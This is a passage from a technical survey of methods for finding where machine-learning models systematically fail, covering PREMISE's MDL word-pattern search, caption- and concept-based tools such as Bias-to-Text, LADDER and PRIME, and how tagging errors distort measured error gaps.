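| "left" | 1,000 | 280 | 220 bits | +187 bits |

The bits used to specify which words are in a combination work like a correction for multiple testing. Picking one word out of 5,000 takes log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits, and requiring 12.3 more bits of evidence is the same as dividing the probability cutoff by 5,000, as the Bonferroni correction does. Proença and colleagues proved a formal version of this for their own MDL method, SSD++. Each step of its search is equivalent to a Bayesian test of the new group against the whole dataset, plus a penalty for the number of hypotheses.

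The other bits PREMISE counts for encoding a pattern make it stricter still. A saving of 33 bits corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the Bonferroni cutoff in the example was 10⁻⁵. Even a word with an error rate of 100% would have to occur in about ten questions before PREMISE accepted it. The threshold depends on how the designers chose to encode a pattern, and Galbrun notes that this freedom exposes MDL methods to the accusation of "putting your fingers on the scale".

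### Why PREMISE also needs Fisher's test

When a pattern joins several words, the sender first states which questions match the whole pattern, separately for right and wrong answers, and then lists only the remaining occurrences of each word. If a slot has alternatives, the sender also states which one each matching question contains. Suppose 100 questions match, 70 with "color", 20 with "colors" and 10 with "colour". The sender picks out the 70 from the 100, then the 20 from the remaining 30. The order in which the sender handles the alternatives doesn't change the total.

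This code saves bits whenever words occur together, even if they are unrelated to errors. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" occur in the same 200 questions, and the model gets 20 of them wrong, the number expected by chance. Listing the two words separately takes 2 × 1,409 bits, and listing them as a pair takes about 1,406. The pair saves over 1,400 bits, far more than "how many" does.

PREMISE therefore also requires every candidate to pass Fisher's test at p < 0.01. When Hedderich and colleagues left the test out on synthetic text, the score for recovering the true patterns fell from above 0.92 to between 0.3 and 0.4. The formula suggests that PREMISE can still pick up chance links with errors when words nearly always appear together. Their co-occurrence alone saves enough bits to offset the bits needed to add the pattern to the model, so only the uncorrected cutoff of 0.01 guards against such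 links. For "San Francisco", about 31 errors instead of 20 would be enough to pass.

### The greedy search

The number of possible pattern sets is far too large to compare them all, so PREMISE builds one step by step:

1. Start with every word encoded on its own, ignoring which answers were right or wrong.
2. Propose candidates: a single word, a pair of words, an existing pattern with a word added, or two existing patterns merged. Skip pairs that rarely occur together.
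3. Compute how much each candidate would shorten the total description, and discard those that fail Fisher's test.
4. Add the best remaining candidate. If it came from a merger, remove the patterns it replaces.
5. Repeat until no candidate shortens the description.

Step 4 keeps the list short. Once the set includes "how" with "many", the sender has already accounted for those occurrences, so "many" alone can save bits only on the remaining questions.

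In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the vocabulary size. The search can also miss patterns, because it reaches a three-word pattern only through a shorter one it has already accepted. It will not find three words that predict errors together if none of them does so alone or in a pair. Hedderich and colleagues say PREMISE has no settings for the user to tune, but they fixed several values themselves, including the significance cutoff, the minimum overlap and the number of neighbours.

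### Recovering planted patterns

The true patterns in real errors are unknown, so the researchers first generated data with known patterns. The standard dataset had 10,000 inputs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They planted patterns of two to five words, each in about 150 inputs, 90% of which had the same label. They then varied the vocabulary size, the balance of the two labels, the strength of the association and the amount of noise.

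They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported patterns that are real) and recall (the share of real patterns that the method reports). Most of the other methods found only fragments of patterns, so the researchers also computed a "soft" F1 that gives credit for fragments. PREMISE scored close to 1. The two most robust of the other methods, a standard subgroup search and a tool called Cortana, mostly stayed below 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, even though the researchers had given the subgroup search the number and length of the patterns.

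In a second test, the researchers planted 12 patterns in about 3,400 real sentences with a vocabulary of 6,000 words. PREMISE's ordinary F1 stayed above 0.92, and it was close to 0.9 for patterns with alternative words. These tests favour PREMISE somewhat, because the planted patterns had exactly the form it searches for. For the patterns with alternatives, the researchers also generated artificial embeddings in which the alternatives lay close together, whereas real embeddings group words less neatly, as "purple" shows.

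### Questions about pictures

The first real test used two models that answer questions about pictures. The Visual7W model chose the right one of four answers 54% of the time, and LXMERT, a newer model for a different question-answering task, scored 70%. The methods returned very different numbers of patterns:

| Method | Approach | Visual7W | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMISE | MDL pattern set | 55 | 75 |
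| Decision tree | each path is a pattern | 4,309 | 3,371 |
| SPuManTE | significance testing | 575 | 951 |
| Subgroup discovery | top *k*, with *k* = 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Classy | ordered list of rules | 19 | 36 |
| Cortana | subgroup discovery | 15 | 2 |
| C-SALT | matrix factorisation | 10 | 11 |
| Ripper | rule learner | 0 | 3 |
| Grab | MDL rule set | 1 | 1 |

A short list isn't necessarily a good one, as the last rows show. Most of Classy's rules contained a single word, and in the subgroup list, ten or more patterns often described the same kind of mistake. Another way to avoid repetition is to order the rules, as Classy does, and apply each one only to inputs that no earlier rule has matched. But then a rule can't be understood without the rules before it. In an example from Proença and colleagues, the fourth rule for classifying animals is "gives no milk". It picks out reptiles and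 amphibians only because earlier rules have removed the birds, the fish and the animals without a backbone.

Of PREMISE's patterns, 29 described errors of the Visual7W model, 41 described errors of LXMERT, and the rest described right answers. Both models had trouble with "how many" questions. For Visual7W, PREMISE also found error patterns about colour and position, such as "left" with "to", and the rarer "on" with "wall" and "hanging". LXMERT's error patterns included "name" with "of", as in "What is the name of this restaurant?", and "letter" or "letters", which occur in questions that require reading text in the image.

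PREMISE found no colour or position patterns for LXMERT, and Hedderich and colleagues suggest that the newer model may handle questions about colour and position better. The evidence for this is thin, because the two models answered different sets of questions, and a missing pattern may only mean that the excess of errors was too small to justify adding the pattern.

The patterns for right answers exposed flaws in the dataset. Visual7W did well on questions with "who", "took" and a word for "photo", because the answer is nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions with "clock" and "time", because the expected answer was usually the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, so the model got credit without telling the time.

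The researchers also added the correct answer to each question as an extra word. "When" was then associated with correct predictions if the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime", and with errors if it was "morning", "afternoon", "evening" or "lunchtime". This makes it easy to check whether a pattern holds for all answers or only for some. Any other recorded property, such as the length or source of a question, could be added in the same way.

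### Names in text, and the comparison with Anchors

The second case study used a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations. The model reached an F1 of 0.93 on news text like its training data but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a broader collection. PREMISE analysed 16,000 sentences with 23,000 distinct words in under four hours on an ordinary computer and returned 190 patterns. These included the Bible names and bracket codes mentioned earlier, as well as "Wall" with "Street" and the possessive "'s", which the two collections label differently.

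The researchers compared this with Anchors, a popular method for explaining single predictions. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines an anchor as a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same prediction, however the rest of the input changes, and looks for the shortest such set. In an example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), four words in a restaurant review were enough to keep the prediction positive 97% of the time. To estimate this percentage, Anchors must run the model on many altered copies of each input. On the name-recognition errors, this took several days on a modern graphics processor and produced about 4,100 distinct patterns, many of them long and specific to one sentence.

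The figures of 190 and 4,100 measure success at different tasks. An anchor identifies the words that keep a single prediction from changing, whether it is right or wrong, and the same words may also appear in many inputs that the model gets right. *MAnchors* (2025) later sped up the search for anchors by reusing earlier rules. To reduce the number of rules, *CFIRE* (2025) merges explanations of single predictions into one set for the whole model. But the merged rules still describe how the model decides, so finding where it fails requires comparing them with the correct answers.

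Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether their patterns could help repair the model. For each of the 50 patterns that saved the most bits, they drew five training sentences from OntoNotes. Two patterns matched no training sentence, which left 240 sentences for further training. Over 20 repetitions, this training raised the average F1 from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for further training on randomly chosen sentences. The standard errors were 0.003 and 0.005, so chance in drawing the sentences does not explain the difference.

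The result shows that the patterns can be used to find useful training sentences. It is less clear what the model learned from them, because some of the patterns reflect different labelling rules. A model that learns the OntoNotes rule for "'s" scores higher without getting better at recognising names. Random sentences are also a weak comparison. Comparing with sentences chosen by the top single words would have shown how much the combinations add.

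### Word order and speed

PREMISE treats each input as an unordered set of words, so it cannot distinguish "Is the dog to the left of the cat?" from "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" A model that confuses left and right may nevertheless answer only one of them correctly.

An older method, GrASP, keeps the order of the words and also uses word classes. One of its patterns, from *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), is "nothing" followed by any positive word, with at most two words in between, so it would match "nothing very good". *GrASP* (2021) applies the method to spam messages that share a structure but hardly any words, where a search for shared words would find little. GrASP also selects its patterns greedily, but the user has to set how many to return and how large the gaps may be.

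Sivaraman and colleagues group PREMISE with methods that tend to become slow with hundreds or thousands of features, while Hedderich and colleagues ran it on 23,000 words. Both descriptions are fair, because a few hours is acceptable for a single analysis but too slow for an interactive tool. Divisi saves time by sampling inputs, 100 by default, and considering only rules that match at least one of them. On 200,000 reviews with 2,000 word features, it was up to 100 times as fast as an exhaustive search, though that search was modelled on a method other than PREMISE. Unlike PREMISE, Divisi also computes the error rates it displays on data that it did not use to find the rules.

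### Use on language models

The weaknesses that PREMISE found are out of date. The Visual7W model dates from 2016 and LXMERT from 2019, which Hedderich and colleagues described in 2023 as having been state of the art "at their time". But failures of newer models can still be concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined problems built from templates with interchangeable values, and found that a few values accounted for a large share of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

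Language models' long answers often can't simply be labeled right or wrong, so Hedderich and colleagues, in *What's the Difference?*, compared two sets of outputs instead. They asked a Llama model for a short story about a doctor's day. When they named the doctor Smith, PREMISE returned the combination of "He" and "he" as a difference. A count confirmed that the doctor's gender had shifted, from 73% women when the prompt gave no name to 99% men when it gave "Smith".

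The paper also tested PREMISE on outputs with planted differences, where it did worse than in 2022. One test made formal emails informal by replacing phrases of up to ten tokens, and PREMISE's F1 was 0.37. It often found only part of a phrase, such as "hope", "email", "finds" and "well" without "I" and "you". With credit for partial matches, its precision was 0.9 and its recall 0.7. Without that credit, the three other methods tested on these emails scored zero. In a test with single adjectives, PREMISE found the frequent ones but missed many of medium frequency, which a simpler subgroup search found reliably. This is consistent with PREMISE's heavy penalty for each pattern it adds.

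An alternative is to ask a language model to name the differences. GPT-4o noticed a shift in the doctors' gender from ten stories per group, too few for PREMISE to detect it. But even with stories cut to two sentences, GPT-4o missed the shift when given 150 or 200 stories per group, while PREMISE found it at every size from 50 upwards. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests the same idea on errors. One of its methods gives GPT-4o only the questions that a model got wrong and asks what they have in common. This can lead to the "ducks" mistake, since a property shared by the errors may be just as common among the right answers. Another method also gives GPT-4o the questions that the model got right.

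People also find such differences hard to see. In a study with 50 participants, fewer than 60% noticed the gender difference between two groups of ten short texts, and only 25% noticed that stories about farms in Kansas and Kenya mentioned different crops. In the farm task, 54% reported differences that were not systematic. Participants who saw the relevant word pattern did better, especially in the farm task. The study measured how much a correct pattern helps, but a misleading one might well make people do worse.

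*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) describes errors with small programs instead of word patterns. Its method, PALLA, collects a model's outputs, uses a checker, such as a compiler, to identify the invalid ones, and groups these by type of error. GPT-5.4-mini then writes short functions that recognise each group. PALLA keeps a function only if it catches invalid outputs and almost never flags valid ones. These functions can take order into account; for example, one detects programs that declare a value constant and later change it.

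For Qwen2.5-1.5B writing TypeScript, the functions caught 99.3% of the invalid programs, and the best three caught 75.2%. For Gemma3-12B on the same task, they caught only 4.0%. The method also needs an automatic checker, and it describes bad outputs but does not identify which requests lead to them.

Kim and colleagues also applied the functions learned from one model to the outputs of others. In MLIR, a language used inside compilers, the functions caught 69.4% of the original model's invalid outputs and 24.4% of other models'. For private details leaked in summaries, the figures were closer, at 83.4% and 68.1%. Some mistakes are common to many models, but one model's error patterns can be a poor guide to another's errors.

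## Building a list of concepts and marking which inputs contain them

A search for word patterns can take its vocabulary from the inputs, but a list of concepts has to come from another source. This is true of text as well as images, because the inputs may express a concept such as counting in many ways.

### Fixed lists, taggers and language models

The simplest concept list is one that somebody writes in advance. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which looks for requests that image generators fail to follow, uses a list of 437 attributes in 29 subcategories. A multimodal model (one that takes both images and text) marks each image by choosing the closest of several related descriptions. This keeps the marks consistent, but the method cannot describe a failure that depends on an attribute missing from the list.

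A large general-purpose list has a different weakness, which is that it may lack the right phrase. Domino picks the nearest phrases to each cluster from a predefined collection. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) ran Domino on animal photographs. Its descriptions of failures on foxes included "a photo of the arctic", which is plausible, but also "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". This is partly a problem with the clusters, since no phrase fits a group of pictures with nothing in common. But a nearest-phrase search always returns something, so the user gets no warning when the right phrase is missing. Lists written for one dataset work better but take more labour. In the same paper, an earlier method with hand-collected words slightly outperformed PRIME on celebrity portraits, for which the earlier method had a very detailed word list.

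PRIME gets its concepts from a general tagging model called Recognize Anything, which lists the objects, colours and actions it detects in each image. PRIME then drops any tag that occurs in fewer than 50, 100 or 200 images, depending on the dataset, which leaves about 100 tags per class. Nobody has to think of the concepts in advance, but the filter removes rare ones, and models often fail on a concept because it is rare.

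Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, argue that general taggers produce tags that vary too much between images to form coherent groups, and that earlier methods mostly describe the main object and neglect the background and image quality. They prompt GPT to compare pairs of images from the dataset, name the differences, and suggest what might make the task difficult. GPT then drafts a set of tags for each attribute, extends it after seeing a sample of the data, and gives every image one tag per attribute. For a picture of a white van, the tags included "background clutter: high" and "image sharpness: high", whereas Domino's phrases were "van" and "delivery". The drawback is that a large multimodal model has to process every image.

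Lists of this kind also depend on how the model is prompted. In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) had seven multimodal models describe animal breeds and foods in general, given either the name or a picture that the model could recognise. With pictures, the share of visible properties among the most frequent terms for animals rose from 16.7% to 32.8%. Close-ups and wider shots of the same subject also produced significantly different descriptions in 41% of the animal comparisons and 71% of the food comparisons. The study did not look for errors, but its result suggests that a list made from class names alone would contain too few visible properties, and that one made from a handful of images would reflect how those images were framed.

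### Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions

Captions offer a way to find concepts that nobody has listed. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) built a method on them called Bias-to-Text, which they describe in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. It handles one class at a time:

1. Take the images of that class that the model got wrong, and have a captioning model describe each in a sentence.
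2. Extract up to 20 keywords, each one to three words long, from the captions.
3. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the wrong images than the right ones.

The third step uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into embeddings in the same space. For a keyword *a*,

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W}\cos(a, x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\cos(a, x)$$

where *W* is the set of misclassified images, *C* the set of correctly classified ones, and cos(*a*, *x*) the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the keyword and the image. (The published scores must be on a larger scale, probably multiplied by 100, because two cosines cannot differ by more than 2.) The subtraction prevents the "ducks" mistake described earlier. Captions of misclassified birds often contain "bird" and "species", but these words fit the other bird pictures equally well and score near zero.

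The main demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. A model trained on it learns to rely on the background and makes mistakes on waterbirds shown on land. For these mistakes, Bias-to-Text returned the keywords "forest", "woods" and "bamboo", the last with a score of 2.85. Kim and colleagues then ranked the waterbird images by their similarity to each keyword and computed an AUC. For "bamboo" it was 0.29, meaning that a correctly classified image was more similar to the word than a misclassified one only 29% of the time. For "bird" it was close to 0.5, the chance level. Across the keywords, the correlation between score and AUC was −0.95.

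That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because both numbers come from the same CLIP similarities on the same images. One compares averages and the other compares ranks, so they would agree even if CLIP were bad at recognising bamboo. The paper's appendix also lists ordinary accuracies for a slightly different set of 20 waterbird keywords. The model got 61.5% of images right for "forest", which scored 2.12, and 95.5% for "eagle", which scored −0.69, but only 50% for "large bird", which had the lowest score. Across the list, the correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.06, or −0.4 without two keywords whose 0% accuracy is probably based on very few images. The score is useful for discarding words like "species", but an analyst should still compute the error rate.

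Kim and colleagues also looked for unknown failures in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. A classifier trained on ImageNet did badly on images of wardrobes with the keyword "cave", stoves with "fire", plate racks with "bucket" and toilet seats with "hole". One of the wardrobes stood in a dark room in a Tanzanian home with an income of $32 a month, and the captioning model produced the caption "the cave is full of surprises". The researchers found a real weakness through the keyword, but they had to look at the pictures and the incomes to see what it was.

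On ImageNet, the classifier was CLIP itself. It tended to label ants as bees when the keyword was "flower", horizontal bars as swings when it was "playground", and stethoscopes as babies' dummies when it was "baby". Accuracy on horizontal bars was 71% overall and 9.5% on images with the keyword "playground". Another keyword for the misclassified ants was "bee", which suggests that the captioning model sometimes made the same mistake as the classifier. In other cases the label was wrong, as with some images labelled "fly" that had the keyword "bee" and did show bees.

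### Using the keywords to repair a model

The keywords can also serve as labels for training. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but it requires a group label for each training image. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to assign these labels by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". They tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which a standard model often fails to recognise blond hair on men. The table gives accuracy in percent.

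| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.6 | 97.3 | 47.7 | 94.9 |
| Best earlier method without group labels | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| DRO with groups from keywords | 90.7 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| DRO with the true groups | 89.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |

The last two rows differ by no more than the variation between training runs, so CLIP's marks were good enough to replace the true labels. These cases are easy to mark because CLIP recognises men and forests well. The researchers also knew which bias to expect when they sorted the bird keywords into land and water.

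A further experiment tested the score by adding keywords to the short text prompts that CLIP compares with images to classify them. On Waterbirds, keywords with positive scores raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 61.7%, and keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. Adding the plain names of the backgrounds raised it only to 53.7%, so the more specific positive-score keywords helped more.

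Bias-to-Text takes little compute. Captioning about 20,000 portraits took half an hour on one graphics card, and the other steps took less than a minute. Some of the words it finds depend on the captioning model. All five models that Kim and colleagues tried led to "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but only one led to "rainforest" and "lake".

### LADDER: concepts that go with right answers

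Captions rarely mention what is missing from an image. If a model misses collapsed lungs when there is no chest drain, the captions of the misclassified images won't usually mention drains, so keywords from those captions would probably not reveal the problem. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for concepts that accompany correct answers and describes the failures by the absence of those concepts.

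The method first fits a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of an image to the embedding space of a model like CLIP, so that the program can compare what the classifier has registered with sentences. It then proceeds as follows for each class:

1. Average the mapped representations of the correctly classified images, and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
2. From a collection of captions or medical reports, retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference.
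3. Give the sentences to GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes five test sentences for each.
4. Average the embeddings of the five sentences, compute the similarity of each image to this average, and mark images below a threshold as lacking the attribute.
5. Report the attribute if the error rate on the images without it exceeds the class's overall error rate by at least 10%.

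The sentences can describe images other than those under study. For the chest X-rays in ChestX-ray14, Ghosh and colleagues used reports from a different collection. The retrieved sentences mentioned both a "chest tube" and "thoracostomy tubes", which GPT-4o could treat as one concept. Sentences can also express relations that separate tags lose. In an artificial dataset, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER identified the position of the boxes as the feature the classifier relied on.

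On real images, LADDER found the known shortcuts, including the chest drain. Accuracy on collapsed lungs was about 98% for images that LADDER marked as having a drain and 31% for the others. Accuracy on waterbirds was 97.3% when the bird was flying and 68.6% when it was not. The paper measures discovery by taking the ten images most typical of each predicted slice and counting how many belong to the true slice. On the medical datasets, LADDER did 50% better by this measure than Domino and another clustering method. GPT-4o could also work from metadata. Given the records of correctly classified breast cancers, it suggested age as a factor, and accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 and over and younger patients.

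The 67-point gap for chest drains is probably too large. LADDER marks images using the classifier's own representation, so a drain the classifier missed may count as absent. It also chose the sentences because they were close to the difference between right and wrong answers, so the marks partly depend on the errors they are meant to explain. Using separate drain annotations, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy on patients without drains for a classifier of the same type. The figures may come from different parts of the data, but the difference is large enough to justify checking the marks against the images.

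LADDER repairs a classifier by retraining its last layer once for each attribute, on held-out data balanced between images with and without that attribute. For a new image, it uses the retrained layer whose attribute is most similar to the image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 76.2% on the chest X-rays, from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, and from 45.6% to 82.5% on a set of mammograms. Retraining the last layer with true group labels gave 70.5%, 88.2% and 68.1% on the same three datasets. LADDER's accuracy on Waterbirds is about the same as Bias-to-Text's, though Bias-to-Text started from a lower accuracy.

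The language model received only text, which kept its total cost to about $28. Replacing the captions from BLIP, an older captioning model, with better ones from GPT-4o raised the Waterbirds figure slightly, from 91.4% to 93.1%.

### How tagging errors change the gap

The marks are themselves a model's predictions, and some of them are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show snow, and that the model under study misclassifies 40% of these and 10% of the other 900. The true gap between snowy images and the rest is 30 points. Now suppose that a tagger finds 80% of the snow and wrongly tags 5% of the other images, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The expected counts are:

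| Images | Number | Model errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With snow | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Without snow | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| With the tag "snow" | 80 + 45 = 125 | 32 + 4.5 = 36.5 | 29.2% |
| Without the tag | 20 + 855 = 875 | 8 + 85.5 = 93.5 | 10.7% |

The measured gap is 18.5 points. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times \big[P(\text{snow} \mid \text{tag}) - P(\text{snow} \mid \text{no tag})\big]$$

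which here is 30 × (0.64 − 0.023). The false tags do most of the damage. Without them, the same tagger would measure a gap of 29.3 points although it misses a fifth of the snow. If it found all the snow but kept its false tags, it would measure 20.7.

Tagging errors shrink the gap more when a concept is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images showed snow, the same tagger would find 8 of them and wrongly tag about 50 others, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to about 4. Missed tags are a bigger problem for sets of concepts. If a tagger finds each of three concepts 80% of the time, independently, it finds all three in only about half of the images that contain them.

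Rezaei and colleagues tested their tagger on 100 butterfly pictures and 55 common tags. On average, 87% of the tags it assigned were correct, and it found 82% of the tags it should have assigned. At these rates, the 30-point gap in the example would appear as about 25 points. That is accurate enough for a search, but these averages come from common tags on clear pictures of butterflies and may not hold for a particular tag on harder images.

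HiBug2 keeps slices with as few as ten images, where a single wrong tag can change the error rate by about ten points. Chen and colleagues argue that wrong tags hardly matter because a few of them do not change the average for a slice, but this is true only of large slices.

The calculation changes if the tagger and the model make mistakes on the same images, which is likely when both have trouble with dark or blurred pictures. If the model gets the wrong answer on all 20 snowy images that the tagger misses, the measured gap falls to 7.5 points. If instead the 45 false tags are all on foggy images that the model gets wrong, the gap rises to 55 points, and the analyst reports a severe problem with snow when the problem is mostly with fog.

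Zhang and colleagues include a safeguard against false matches in GH-ESD, which looks for failures of models that locate objects in images. Their tagger is Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model. It receives a hypothesis such as "bicycle lying on the ground" together with the relevant region of the image, and the program converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

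where *z* is the raw score that Qwen2.5-VL gives each answer. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more frequent as *c* rises. Zhang and colleagues sort the regions by score, fit a line within each of a series of overlapping windows, and keep the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This removes some random false matches. But a window may contain as few as five regions, and the steepest of many short lines can easily pass 0.2 by chance. (The paper also tests a stricter version based on rank correlation.) The safeguard doesn't help when the tagger is confident that fog is snow and the other model fails in fog.

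On a new benchmark, GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the same ten-image measure used for LADDER, and the best competing method scored 0.63. Annotators spent 1,500 hours building the benchmark, matching errors in about 12,000 images to 42 hypotheses and correcting the outlines of objects. Few projects have that much time for annotation. A quicker check is to inspect a random sample of images with and without the tag, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. This gives four error rates for the tagger, which are enough to correct the gap and to show whether the tagger's mistakes coincide with the model's.

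### Ambiguous tags, synonyms and granularity

A correct tag can still mislead the person reading it. In PRIME, a model's accuracy was 35% on fox images set in a zoo and tagged "white", against 82% on foxes in general. A reader will probably imagine white foxes, but the white thing may be a wall or another animal. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects most adjectives. It helps to name the object together with the property, as HiBug2 does with "object color: white", or to point the tagger to a region, as GH-ESD does. Attributes can also be vague. In HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, tags for the attribute "wheel" described the wheel's shape in some images and its colour in others.

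Forcing the tagger to choose a tag creates errors when no tag fits. For example, if every image must have a background colour, a close-up with no visible background gets an arbitrary one. HiBug2 therefore adds the tag "not visible".

Synonyms and spelling variants can split the evidence for one concept or repeat it. Bias-to-Text lists "flower" and "flowers" separately, and "illustration" alongside "vector illustration" and "hand drawn illustration". If a tagger labels half of the snowy images "snow" and the other half "winter", the comparison group for each tag contains the other half of the snowy images. If it assigns both tags to the same images, the search reports one failure twice. PRIME's results for cats include "tiger" with "walk" and "bengal tiger" with "walk", both at 28.57% accuracy, so they very likely describe the same pictures. LADDER's five test sentences reduce this problem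 by expressing one concept in several ways.

How specific a tag should be depends on the failure. If a model fails only in bamboo forests, the tag "plant" may cover so many images the model handles well that the gap in error rates disappears. A tag for one species of bamboo would have a large gap but too few images to test. The experiment with CLIP prompts suggests that general names often leave out useful information. An analyst can keep several levels of detail on the list and use the error rates to choose between them, but this requires more tests and produces more overlapping results.

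### Specialist domains

All of these sources depend on models trained mostly on everyday pictures. When Kim and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to chest X-rays, the captioning model produced captions such as "broken nose". For satellite images it wrote "city from the air", which is true of nearly all of them. *ConceptScope* (2025) gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits CLIP's internal activity into many separate features. It also recognised concepts less well on specialised datasets of facial emotions and textures than on general ones.

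Ghosh and colleagues replaced CLIP with versions trained on chest X-rays and mammograms. They also tested whether descriptions written by multimodal models could replace existing text. On everyday photographs, LADDER worked about as well with LLaVA's descriptions as with retrieved captions. On chest X-rays, it worked better with real radiology reports than with descriptions from two specialised models.

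For mammograms, the researchers had no collection of free-text reports, so they used sentences generated from templates, such as "there is a mass in the right breast", that covered about ten kinds of finding. These templates amount to a predefined set of attributes, which is what the LADDER paper criticises earlier methods for relying on. Any attribute the templates didn't cover had to come from the metadata. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) takes reports or metadata as a standard input alongside medical images, and combines them to find attributes such as the angle from which the image was taken.

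## Searching for sets of concepts with high error rates

Once a tagger has marked the concepts in every input, finding the combinations on which a model fails mostly requires counting, but there can be millions of combinations. A list of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 3,921,225 sets of four, for a total of 4,087,975 sets including the single concepts. A method that handles one class at a time has to repeat the search for each class.

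But most of these sets match hardly any images. Suppose a class has 5,200 images with ten tags each. Ten tags form 210 different sets of four, so the images contain 1,092,000 sets of four, counting repeats. If a set must match at least 30 images to qualify, at most 36,400 sets can qualify, less than 1% of all possible sets of four. Requiring a minimum number of images therefore makes the search manageable and excludes error rates that depend on a handful of images.

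### Size, drop and minimality

PRIME, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, tests every set of up to four tags within each class. It reports a set *S* of *n* tags as a "failure mode" if three conditions hold:

1. At least *s* images of the class have all the tags in *S*.
2. The model's accuracy on these images, *A*(*S*), is at least *a* points below its accuracy on the whole class.
3. The set is minimal, meaning that every tag in it matters. Removing any tag *t* must give a group of images on which the model does clearly better:

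$$A(S \setminus \{t\}) \ge A(S) + b_n \quad \text{for every } t \in S$$

In the published lists, *a* is 30 points and *s* is 30 or 100 images, depending on the dataset. The margin $b_n$ is 10 points for pairs, 5 for sets of three and 2.5 for sets of four. Without the third condition, a failure on "branch" would reappear as "branch" with "tree", because most pictures of a branch also show a tree. The margin for sets of four has little effect, though, because one error in a group of 30 images changes the accuracy by 3.3 points.

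On Living17, a collection of 88,400 pictures of 17 kinds of animal, the full search took less than five minutes. Rezaei and colleagues also wrote a faster, greedy version that extends only the most harmful tags, but it misses some failure modes. Unlike PREMISE's step-by-step search for word patterns, the full search can find tags that are harmful together but harmless individually.

Their main example is the class "ape". The model recognised 86.23% of all apes but only 41.88% of those with the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". The drop was about the same on images that had played no part in the search:

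| Tags | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|
| "black" | 73.21% |
| "hang" | 70.09% |
| "branch" | 69.23% |
| "hang", "branch" | 56.33% |
| "hang", "black" | 56.25% |
| "branch", "black" | 54.67% |
| "hang", "branch", "black" | 41.18% |

Removing any tag from the full set raises accuracy by 13 to 15 points, far more than the required 5. No single tag comes near the 30-point cutoff, so a search limited to single concepts would have missed the problem. The last figure is probably imprecise. It could come from 14 right answers on 34 images, for example, and with so few images, chance alone could move it by 15 points in either direction.

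### Unseen and generated images

PRIME found 132 failure modes on Living17: 36 with one tag, 68 with two, 24 with three and 4 with four. The paper doesn't explain why its published list includes a few where accuracy drops by less than the 30-point cutoff. For instance, the model's accuracy is 82.5% on cats tagged "hide" and "stand", against 89.6% on all cats.

On unseen images, about 86% of the Living17 failure modes still showed a drop of at least 25 points. On CelebA, where the model classified people as young or old, about 79% showed a drop of at least 20 points. Across datasets and settings, the correlation between a set's drop in the search and its drop on unseen images was between 0.60 and 0.85. Raising *s* and *a* produced fewer but more reliable failure modes.

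Rezaei and colleagues then took the failure modes with three tags and measured the average drop on unseen images with all three tags, with two of them, and with one:

| Dataset | Three tags | Two tags | One tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity13 (broad categories of object) | 34.8 points | 25.3 | 14.9 |
| Living17 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 23.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 23.3 | 16.8 | 9.0 |

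The minimality condition guarantees that the model does worse with all three tags than with any two of them on the images used for the search. It does not guarantee that pairs are harder than single tags, or anything about new images, so the table is good evidence that each tag usually contributes to the failure.

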